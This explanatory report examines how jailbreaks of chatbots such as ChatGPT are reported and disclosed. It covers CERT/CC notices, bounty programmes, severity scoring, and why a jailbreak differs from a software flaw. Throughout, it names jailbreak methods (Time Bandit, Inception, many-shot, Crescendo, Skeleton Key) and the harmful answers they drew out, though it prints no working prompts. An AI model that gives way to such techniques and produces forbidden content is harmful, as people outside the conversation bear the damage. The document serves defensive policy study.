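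CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its notice on 30 January 2025, after 45 days, the longest it usually waits. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) credits Kuszmar and describes how the jailbreak works but does not include a complete prompt.

CERT/CC also ran its own test of the jailbreak, which gives the report some independent support. ChatGPT removed the test prompt for violating its usage policies but then answered it, so one safeguard had apparently detected the violation without stopping the model from responding.

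The notice is inconsistent about OpenAI's response. It says OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models safer. The quotation does not mention a specific fix. Elsewhere, the notice lists OpenAI's status as "unknown" and says CERT/CC has received no statement from OpenAI. It gives no date for the fix and does not say whether anyone repeated the test afterwards.

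On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published a second notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Kuszmar had reported one jailbreak, Inception, which uses a fictional scenario, and Jacob Liddle had reported the other. Each jailbreak worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. Some companies had more time to respond than others.

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
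|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft has no entry, although the notice lists its Copilot assistant as affected. Because the publication date was shared, X had about a third as much time as OpenAI before publication.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replied that the report described "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC says various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement and does not name the companies that made changes. CERT/CC calls the jailbreaks "low severity on their own" but warns that their success across so many services increases the risk.

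CERT/CC gave these reports a fixed timetable and a public record, which an individual would have struggled to get. It was less successful at getting companies to explain what they had done.

### A report that got only an automated reply

The best-documented case of a report that seems to have led to no action involves another company, xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. Rich Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he found a universal jailbreak of one of its models. xAI's bounty programme excluded problems with model behaviour and directed people to a separate safety email address. He emailed that address with screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

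This is Barton-Cooper's own account, from an essay he wrote with Adam Gleave to argue for better reporting channels. The essay does not include xAI's side. Someone at the company may have read his report and acted on it, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying. A written acknowledgement could later help someone show that a company knew about a danger and failed to act. They cite legal scholars who warned of this incentive in 2024, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer messages.

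### Whether companies fixed the problem before publication

Nobody has published figures on how often companies fixed privately reported jailbreaks before the finders made them public. The public accounts of private reports to OpenAI don't show this either, because none includes the date OpenAI changed a model or filter in response.

| Jailbreak reported privately | What finders, coordinators or journalists say about a fix |
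|---|---|
| Strings from open models | Companies blocked the published examples but not new ones |
| Crescendo | Microsoft updated its products, and one unnamed organisation improved its filters |
| Many-shot | Anthropic added protections to its own systems |
| Skeleton Key | Microsoft updated its products |
| Time Bandit | OpenAI "has mitigated" it |
| Inception and the second jailbreak | Unnamed companies altered their services |

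Outsiders often have to infer that a jailbreak has been fixed from the fact that it no longer works when they try it. SecurityWeek could not reproduce two jailbreaks of GPT-4o that a researcher had disclosed in 2024 through a Mozilla bounty programme, and concluded that OpenAI had patched them. That is plausible, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence for it.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers who publish papers are more likely to document whom they told, and journalists are more likely to cover a jailbreak that still works. If someone reported a jailbreak and OpenAI quietly fixed it, neither side may have had a reason to make that public. People whose reports were ignored may have given up without saying so publicly. These omissions could bias the record in either direction.

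Even while GPT-4 was available, retesting a jailbreak after publication could show only whether it still worked, not when it had stopped working.

### How much of a jailbreak to publish

Publishing the full prompts lets other researchers check a claim. Souly and colleagues could check Yong and colleagues' bomb-making example because the method was public. Russinovich and colleagues, who had to rebuild many-shot jailbreaking themselves, could not tell whether their version was as strong as the original. Researchers could instead ask for the prompts privately, as long as the finder or someone else keeps them and decides fairly who may see them.

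Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some finders go public partly to force a quick fix. The response to "Godmode" suggests that this can work, but it doesn't work reliably, since the persona prompt from Jailbreak Chat kept working long after it was published. A fixed publication date would also put pressure on the company, without requiring the finder to release a working prompt.

Businesses that build products on a model have good reason to want a warning, because they can add their own filters. CERT/CC's two notices show that a warning can name the affected products and the risk without including a full prompt. Ordinary ChatGPT users have less need for a warning. Microsoft pointed out that Crescendo, for example, did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the system.

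The main reason to withhold a prompt is that someone could use it immediately, which matters most for a universal jailbreak. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media. They cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram has been training members in jailbreaking, so there are real groups that might misuse a published prompt.

Researchers who favour full publication reply that attackers would soon find the same methods anyway. Zou and colleagues made this argument about their search program, and Anthropic made it about many-shot jailbreaking. Yong and colleagues offer some evidence for it, noting that two other groups reported similar weaknesses in rare languages shortly after their own paper came out. But these were all researchers, and a less skilled attacker may take much longer to reach the same simple idea. Even a few weeks'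 delay could give a company enough time to improve a filter.

Withholding the exact prompts may not protect much if the description of the attack is detailed. Russinovich and colleagues built their own version of many-shot jailbreaking without Anthropic's materials, and it worked well against GPT-4. Leaving out the prompts is more useful when their wording took a lot of trial and error to find, or when the likely attackers could copy a prompt but not write one.

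Some arguments for openness also depend on how capable the models are. Anthropic justified publishing in 2024 partly by arguing that models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to find and fix weaknesses early. Zou and colleagues likewise thought their release would add little harm "for the time being", since other jailbreaks were already public, but they expected the risks to grow. These arguments were reasonable for GPT-4 but are weaker for models that OpenAI itself treats as potentially able to help a novice create a biological threat.

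Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which finders keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but may publish a general account after a fix or an agreed period. Before then, finders could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the value of a public warning and prevent a company from keeping a report secret by never fixing the problem. It would help less with replication, because other researchers would still need a way to get the prompts.

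## Why disclosing a jailbreak differs from disclosing a software flaw

In September 2026 the security firm Hacktron announced that three of its researchers had taken over OpenAI staff's ChatGPT accounts and reached one of the company's private code repositories. They had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to help combine a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system. They left a harmless proposed code change as proof, stopped, and told OpenAI. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reports that, according to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty on 1 September.

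OpenAI repaired the flaw by narrowing the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoking the affected tokens and sessions, according to a statement in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. (These tokens are digital passes that keep someone signed in, not the units of text that a model processes.) Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* dates the break-in to 25 July and the announcement to 18 September, so Hacktron waited 55 days before going public.

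A jailbreak report would differ at almost every step. Suppose the researchers had found a prompt that got ChatGPT to explain how to make a poison. OpenAI would have no token to revoke, and other people could still use a variant of the prompt even if OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts or blocked their exact wording. Hacktron's proof did no damage, but the proof of this jailbreak would be the poison instructions themselves. OpenAI's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it would pay nothing, and nobody could say when it had become safe to publish.

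Coordinated disclosure depends on many assumptions about the flaw, the repair, the people at risk and the person who reports it. Some of these assumptions fail badly for jailbreaks, while others fail almost as often for ordinary software as for jailbreaks.

### Whether a jailbreak is a discrete defect

A software flaw is usually in a specific part of the code. Hacktron's break-in used two flaws in different companies' software, and each company could repair its own. A model-level jailbreak has no faulty line of code to repair. OpenAI gives this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks from its security bounty policy, writing that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

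It isn't clear how to count jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, which a company could treat as 1,405 flaws, as a smaller number of groups with similar wording, or as just two underlying flaws, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Software flaws usually get separate identifiers if a company could fix them independently. That rule doesn't give a clear count for jailbreaks, because a company can block each prompt separately, but one change to its safety training may affect hundreds of them.

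Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that many problems with machine-learning models do not fit the security term "vulnerability". The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem that results from an exploitable weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker reads data they shouldn't see, alters something or stops the service from working. A typical jailbreak does none of these, because the service only answers a user's question and nobody's data leaks.

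Cattell and colleagues propose the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design. Developers would record that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for. They would widen the scope when unforeseen uses became common. Automated checks would reproduce reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

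This definition suits jailbreaks better because it compares the model's behaviour with a stated policy. It also prevents a company from dismissing a report just because no data leaked. But OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model built on deep learning, so it could argue that a new one is not "unexpected", as the definition requires. "Unintended" would be a better test.

Another view is that AI needs no special category. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an outcome-based position, in which how a system fails matters less than whether the failure violates a security property. A command that leaks private data is then a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This works well for prompt injection that steals a user's files, but less well for jailbreaks, because the forbidden answer may violate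 no traditional security property. Companies' policies make a similar distinction, as Piao and colleagues found jailbreaks in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 91% for vulnerabilities defined by security goals.

A defender of the outcome-based view could add the property that the system withholds what its policy forbids, which would make every jailbreak a vulnerability. But calling a jailbreak a vulnerability would not help anyone find its cause, and security engineers normally need to know the cause of a flaw to fix it.

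### Whether the company can remove it

Google also excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for flaws in its AI products, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports the exclusion and adds that Google still encourages people to report jailbreaks. Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

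Google's reason may be sound for the model itself, but it is weaker for the filters around it, which a company can retrain quickly. A bounty pays per flaw, so a company that paid for every jailbreak might end up paying for endless rewordings of the same one. That is a fair reason not to pay for each prompt, but neither it nor Google's reason justifies leaving a finder without an acknowledgement, a named contact or news of what the company did. OpenAI asks people to report jailbreaks through a separate form so that its researchers can use them to improve the model.

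Software companies can't always remove a flaw either. Spectre, a group of flaws in the design of computer processors, became public in January 2018. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and start the work early, and Spectre let an attacker infer secret data from traces of that work. Manufacturers couldn't simply turn off the guessing, because it makes processors fast. They changed later designs and released updates against particular forms of the attack, though some updates slowed computers down. Researchers kept finding new variants for years.

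Jailbreaks present a similar difficulty. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, an ability its developer wants to keep. Yet the researchers who found Spectre used coordinated disclosure. The main processor companies had about seven months' notice, and the variants received CVE identifiers. So the lack of a complete fix does not by itself make private reporting or an embargo pointless.

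Social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving access or information, is an even closer parallel to jailbreaking. A company can't patch its employees, so it trains them, requires a second person to approve large payments and limits what any one account can do. Its security team assumes that some employee will eventually be fooled and tries to keep the damage small. OpenAI's combination of safety training, classifiers and account bans follows the same logic. Many bounty programmes also exclude social engineering, partly because a report that someone fell for a trick gives engineers little to repair.

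A patch for an ordinary software flaw can also miss variants of the attack. In March 2023 researchers found a way to take over ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI first responded with a rule that matched suspicious text. According to the finder's account, reproduced by Security Affairs, other researchers found several ways around the rule within a couple of hours of his announcement. Much the same happens when a company blocks a known jailbreak prompt. But one of those researchers later wrote that OpenAI had confirmed a complete fix for the account takeover flaw, and no company has been able to give the same assurance about jailbreaks of a general-purpose chatbot.

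### Whether it belongs to one product and version

A security notice normally names a product and its affected versions, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, as the 2025 CERT/CC notice on two jailbreaks showed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a system for reporting AI flaws, notes that coordination is particularly difficult when a flaw affects several AI systems.

Software flaws, like jailbreaks, can affect several companies. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that libheif, the image-processing library that Hacktron exploited, is also part of products from Slack, Meta and GitHub. When the maintainers of a shared library fix a flaw, every company that uses the library can install the same fix. But two chatbots that are vulnerable to the same jailbreak may share no component. Each company has to adjust its own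 model or filter and test the result separately, and one may succeed where the other fails.

Finding out whom to warn is also harder. In principle, Dana could look up which products contain a faulty library, but she would have to try a jailbreak on each model to learn whether it works there. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would tag reports by model and subject, so that Meta could subscribe to reports on Llama 3.3 and a government agency to those on cybersecurity. This would help reports reach the right people, but someone would still have to test which models each jailbreak affects.

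Confidentiality agreements can hinder warnings about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether people who submit a jailbreak to OpenAI's or Anthropic's private bounties may tell other affected developers. By contrast, when OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets it inform coordination centres or government agencies without the vendor's consent in some circumstances. Nothing about jailbreaks requires stricter confidentiality, so companies could remove this obstacle by changing their agreements.

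Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a model on a company's servers often can't see which version they have, and can't reproduce a problem after the company has changed the model. This is true of most online services, whether or not they use AI. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, but it also generally excludes flaws on the company's own servers and reserves CVE identifiers for software that OpenAI distributes to others. The weakness in OpenAI's login system would therefore probably not have qualified either.

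### Whether it works every time

Dana's flaw returned a stranger's file whenever she asked for one, but the same jailbreak prompt may work once and then fail four times. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report about a model therefore has to meet a statistical standard. They give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to make mistakes, so a report that it missed one email is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. Some failures, however, are so serious that a developer cannot accept even one.

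To qualify for the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) describes, a prompt injection attack on ChatGPT's agents must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes sense for prompt injection, where the attacker may get only one chance with each victim, but it would suit jailbreaks badly because a person who wants a forbidden answer can usually try again.

Some software attacks are also unreliable. Certain flaws appear only when two operations happen to run in a particular order, and attacks on a program's memory often crash the program. TechRadar quotes Hacktron's researchers as saying that they sent thousands of images to companies' systems and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. They said they knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed.

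But engineers who understand a software flaw can usually check the repair by reading the code. If the missing check is now there, they don't need to repeat the attack thousands of times. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so a company has to rely on sampling. If a jailbreak fails n times in a row and the attempts are independent, then with 95% confidence:

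true success rate < about 3 ÷ n

After 300 failed attempts, the jailbreak could still work 1% of the time. To show that it works on fewer than one attempt in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 failed attempts. Even then, it would have tested only that prompt, not the variants an attacker might write next. For the most dangerous subjects, where one success may be too many, no practical number of tests gives the assurance Dana got from an error message and a corrected line of code.

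The evidence can be unreliable too, because a chatbot may invent what it appears to reveal. Uzonyi (2026) calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem" in *URGENT*, a report to OpenAI's bounty programme about private data leaking between ChatGPT users. Uzonyi says reviewers reopened the report before accepting it. It eventually received the highest priority rating and $2,000. A company can compare an apparent data leak with its own records, but it may need a subject expert to check a jailbroken answer about a weapon, and some instructions would be too dangerous to test.

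### Whether anyone can score its severity

CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, does not measure the main harm a jailbreak does. Its base score counts only losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a jailbreak causes none of these, version 3.1 sets the whole score to 0 out of 10, however easy the attack is.

Someone could argue that getting past a refusal is a small loss of integrity, which version 3.1 rates at 0.22. With the same ease of attack as Dana's flaw, the calculation would be:

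3.89 + (6.42 × 0.22) ≈ 5.30

The jailbreak would score 5.3, or "medium", whether it produced a rude joke or working instructions for a nerve agent, because the content of the answer is not part of the formula.

The severity of a jailbreak also depends on facts outside the product. In its criteria for reports about AI, Google (2023) excluded harmful answers already available online, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* do the same. This is reasonable, since such an answer adds little to what an attacker could already find. But a reviewer then has to know what a determined person could learn elsewhere, and two experts may disagree.

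A jailbreak can become more serious over time, whereas the risk from a software flaw tends to fall as customers install the patch. If a jailbreak still works on a more capable model, the same prompt may get a better answer to a dangerous request. A severity score from last year could then be too low.

Software scores also have weaknesses. The basic CVSS score is the same for a server that holds holiday photographs and one that holds medical records, so companies adjust for such differences by judgement. OpenAI's policy allows it to change a report's priority and reward according to likelihood or impact, at its sole discretion. A November 2025 copy of the policy lists rewards of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability and a maximum of $20,000. Hacktron reached internal code and received $6,500. OpenAI said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, not for the actions against the forum's software.

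Imperfect scoring is not new, and companies could build a better scale for jailbreaks. But the scale would have to measure how useful and dangerous an answer is, which requires knowledge of chemistry, biology or crime that a software security team may not have.

### Whether secrecy protects people until the fix

An embargo on publishing a flaw makes sense if attackers don't already know about it, the company can use the time to remove it, and publication is safe afterwards. The usual justification, given in OpenAI's CVE policy, is that keeping a flaw private can protect OpenAI's users and systems until there is a solution or sufficient mitigation.

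The first two conditions often hold for jailbreaks, at least in part. A new method may stay unknown to most attackers for a while, and a company can use that time to train a filter on it. The third condition is harder to meet. Once OpenAI had revoked the forum's tokens, the description of that weakness was of little use against OpenAI. But a published jailbreak can still be useful after the company has blocked it, because readers can alter it or try it on another company's model.

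Taken literally, this argument would justify keeping every jailbreak secret indefinitely, since the underlying weakness may never disappear. But a company could use the same argument to hide its failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to jailbreak bounties on these grounds, because the bounties' confidentiality agreements have no fixed end. By contrast, OpenAI asks people who report ordinary vulnerabilities to wait for its permission before disclosing them, and aims to give that permission within 90 days.

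The researchers who found Spectre published while protection was still incomplete, because waiting for every affected processor to go out of use would have taken many years. An embargo on a jailbreak can likewise give the company time to make the attack harder, then end on an agreed date. A deadline is more important for jailbreaks than for ordinary flaws because there may be no patch whose release would end the embargo.

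The public can also do less with a warning about a jailbreak. Customers who read a bank's description of a telephone scam are less likely to fall for it, but describing a jailbreak makes the public no safer until a company changes a model, a filter or its access rules. This strengthens the case for keeping a jailbreak secret briefly, as long as those who can act on it are told in the meantime.

### Who is at risk

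Coordinated disclosure usually treats a product's customers as the people who need protection. Ferncliff's customers stored their files on the faulty server, so they had reason to want prompt notice, and they could install the patch themselves. With a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker. The victim may be someone who has never used ChatGPT, such as the target of a threatening letter or the owner of a computer that a criminal breaks into using the chatbot.

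This weakens an important pressure on the company. Customers who learn that their files are exposed may move to a competitor, and the fear of losing them encourages the company to act quickly. The people a jailbreak endangers can't apply that pressure because they have no subscription to cancel, and some customers may even prefer a model that refuses less. Governments and the press can represent the wider public, but only if someone tells them about the problem.

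Software flaws also harm people who aren't customers. In 2016 attackers took over large numbers of insecure internet cameras and other devices and used them to disrupt websites, which the cameras' owners may not have noticed. A year later, criminals exploited an unpatched flaw at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and stole data on more than 140 million people, most of whom had never chosen to do business with it. People who work in software security have therefore already dealt with flaws that harm someone other than the person who can install a fix.

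Jailbreak techniques can also harm users. A prompt injection may use one to make ChatGPT act against its user. A teenager who gets past a refusal about self-harm is both the user and the person at risk. So the assumption that users are the people at risk fails for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but not for all.

A jailbreak can contribute to a serious crime even while ChatGPT's servers, accounts and stored data remain secure. The camera attack and the Equifax theft, by contrast, both began when an outsider gained control of a system or took data from it.

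### Whether the tester has legal protection

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, so security researchers rely on a safe harbour that protects them from legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people who test AI models have similar protection. It found that the major companies' terms prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaking, and allowed the companies to close researchers' accounts or sue them.

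Longpre and colleagues point to two US laws that companies could use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to a prompt sent through an ordinary account. But Longpre and colleagues note that when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, it alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

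A closed account is the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, although they also say enforcement of usage policies is often lax. They say the uncertainty leads some researchers to study milder problems or to share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, so it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred completely and can't show how large the effect is.

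"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance. The company would not be the only judge of who had acted in good faith. Protection would depend on what researchers did, not who they were, so a criminal could not escape responsibility just by claiming to be a researcher.

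OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal. Its bounty policy now covers research on "model issues" if the researcher follows the rules, but those rules fit jailbreaks poorly. Researchers must communicate about vulnerabilities through the Bugcrowd programme, which does not accept jailbreaks. They must also stay within scope, and jailbreaks are out of scope for rewards. OpenAI probably does not intend to trap anyone, but a cautious university lawyer might still want clearer wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise warn that safe harbours may not clearly apply where a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

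Software researchers do not have complete protection either. They faced lawsuits for years before companies adopted safe harbours, and the US Department of Justice announced only in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Hacktron's researchers tested the forum, which The Hacker News reports was outside OpenAI's bounty programme, but OpenAI still thanked and paid them.

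Dana could prove her case with harmless files from her own accounts, but a jailbreak researcher may have to make a model produce forbidden material to prove that it will, and some of that material is illegal to create or possess. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company's promise not to sue cannot protect anyone from criminal charges. They recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for this kind of testing.

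### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of the differences between disclosing a jailbreak and disclosing a software flaw are of degree, because software security already deals with milder forms of the same problems and could extend its methods to jailbreaks. CERT/CC coordinated reports across many companies long before chatbots existed. The researchers who found Spectre kept it under embargo even though there was no complete fix, and online services had already hidden their version numbers for years. Legal protection depends mainly on what companies and governments are willing to promise.

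A more fundamental difference is that a company can't inspect a model to establish that a jailbreak is gone. It can only report how often the attack failed in a particular set of tests, so "fixed" means less for a jailbreak than for a missing check in a server's code. Another is that the harm comes from what an answer enables someone to do, while CVE's definition of a vulnerability and CVSS's formula were both designed around loss of control over a system. Giving a jailbreak a higher CVSS score would not correct that mismatch.

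OpenAI is therefore right that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs, but this justifies changing only part of the disclosure process. A company can still acknowledge a report, agree on a deadline, warn other developers and protect the finder. Instead of a CVSS score and the number of the patched version, its notice could state which policy the jailbreak defeated, how useful the answers were, and how often the attack worked before and after the fix.

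The first of the two deeper differences may not last. Deng and colleagues changed how often an attack worked on a small open model by strengthening a few of the model's internal components. If researchers could reliably trace a jailbreak to such components in a large model and show that a repair had removed the cause, verifying the fix would be more like checking a line of code. The second difference would remain, because someone would still have to judge how dangerous the answer was.

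## Reporting channels and severity scales for jailbreaks

Someone who finds a jailbreak of ChatGPT has few places to send it. Two of OpenAI's three bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks, and the third accepts only universal jailbreaks in biology, from people OpenAI has vetted. Everyone else can fill in a feedback form or go to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, as the finder of Time Bandit did. How a company treats a report depends largely on how serious it thinks the jailbreak is, and the industry only began to work on a common severity scale in 2026.

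### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in the company's software and services, launched in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In spring 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum reward for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000, as it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*, but a November 2025 copy of the rules still listed $20,000.

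In November 2026 OpenAI raised the ordinary rewards too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new rates to bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's was older than that.

None of this money is for jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward academics "in some very limited cases" for research papers on model safety.

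OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that are not ordinary security flaws. Its scope includes attacks that hijack a user's agent through planted text, leaks of information about how OpenAI's models reason, and ways to evade an account ban. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

Despite its name, the programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks could meet the second condition, since OpenAI says nobody can fix them directly.

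The Bio Bounty began in 2025 as a series of short campaigns, on ChatGPT agent and then on GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find one prompt that got answers to all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

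OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT did not qualify. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the campaigns into an ongoing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty | Bio Bounty |
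|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2023 | March 2026 | 2025, continuous since July 2026 |
| Scope | Flaws in software and services | Listed AI harms, many involving agents | Universal biology jailbreaks of named models |
| Jailbreaks | Excluded | Excluded | The only thing it pays for |
| Entry | Public | Public | Application, then acceptance by OpenAI |
| Highest reward | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 | $50,000 |
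| Confidentiality | Until OpenAI permits release, which it aims to do within 90 days | No term in the launch announcement | Agreement that the tester signs before taking part |

From late July 2026, the Bio Bounty covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI intended to add later frontier models. It said it would tell researchers in the programme about changes of scope, so someone outside the programme may not know whether a jailbreak of GPT-6 qualifies.

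### A rude chatbot and a biology jailbreak

Suppose a user finds a persona prompt that makes ChatGPT swear at them. They can describe the prompt on the feedback form but can expect no payment, because the Security Bug Bounty excludes prompts that get the model to say bad things, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what the Safety Bug Bounty will not reward. This seems reasonable, since the user asked for the insults, which harmed nobody. The user has also signed no confidentiality agreement.

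Ifeoma, a microbiologist, finds a single prompt that gets ChatGPT to answer a wide range of forbidden questions about dangerous pathogens. Her finding is far more serious, but the first two programmes exclude it as well. To use the Bio Bounty, she has to send OpenAI her name, affiliation and experience, wait for it to accept her, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Her prompt then has to get a model that is in scope to answer all of OpenAI's own questions. If it fails on one of them, OpenAI may choose to give her a smaller award.

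If OpenAI turns Ifeoma down, she can only use the same form as Marek. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they have needed personal contacts at companies to get the right team to notice a finding, and Ifeoma may have none. Vetting makes sense when OpenAI is inviting strangers to attack its models with dangerous questions, but less so when someone already has a working jailbreak and wants to report it.

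The jailbreaks that the programmes invite people to report depend on subject as well as severity. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High for both biological and cybersecurity risk, but none of the three programmes publicly invites reports of universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks.

Ifeoma's prompt may also work on other companies' chatbots, and she would have to report it to each company separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's chatbot. They could mark an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method, and Google did not acknowledge the report. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

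### How many AI companies accept jailbreak reports

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, identified from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files that list a website's security contact. They found a policy or contact for 168 companies and neither for the other 96 (36%).

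Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them separately sorted a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The team also used archived copies to trace how the policies had changed since 2018.

Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks. Three of them (27%) put jailbreaks in scope and eight excluded them, so about 1% of the whole sample expressly invited such reports. The share of companies that would act on a jailbreak report could be higher, because 115 had a reporting channel but did not mention AI, and some of those may accept reports of AI flaws in practice.

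Piao and colleagues class OpenAI as one of eight "back channel" companies, which mention AI problems but direct reports about them outside the formal programme and pay nothing for those reports. The researchers could not assess private programmes such as the Bio Bounty, and their data end in 2025, before OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty. That programme also excludes jailbreaks, so the description still fits most jailbreak reports.

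The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions.

This mismatch is limited evidence about jailbreaks, because a chatbot can produce a false or discriminatory answer without an attack. Accepting jailbreak reports might therefore have prevented few of these incidents. The database also depends on press coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include visible harms than flaws that companies fix quietly. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track harmful content and share the data with outside researchers, but they do not argue that bounties should cover all of it.

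### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much could depend on the severity of one jailbreak. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for general use. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials two days later about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called.

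On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, about a day after Amazon's calls.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to other models and reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

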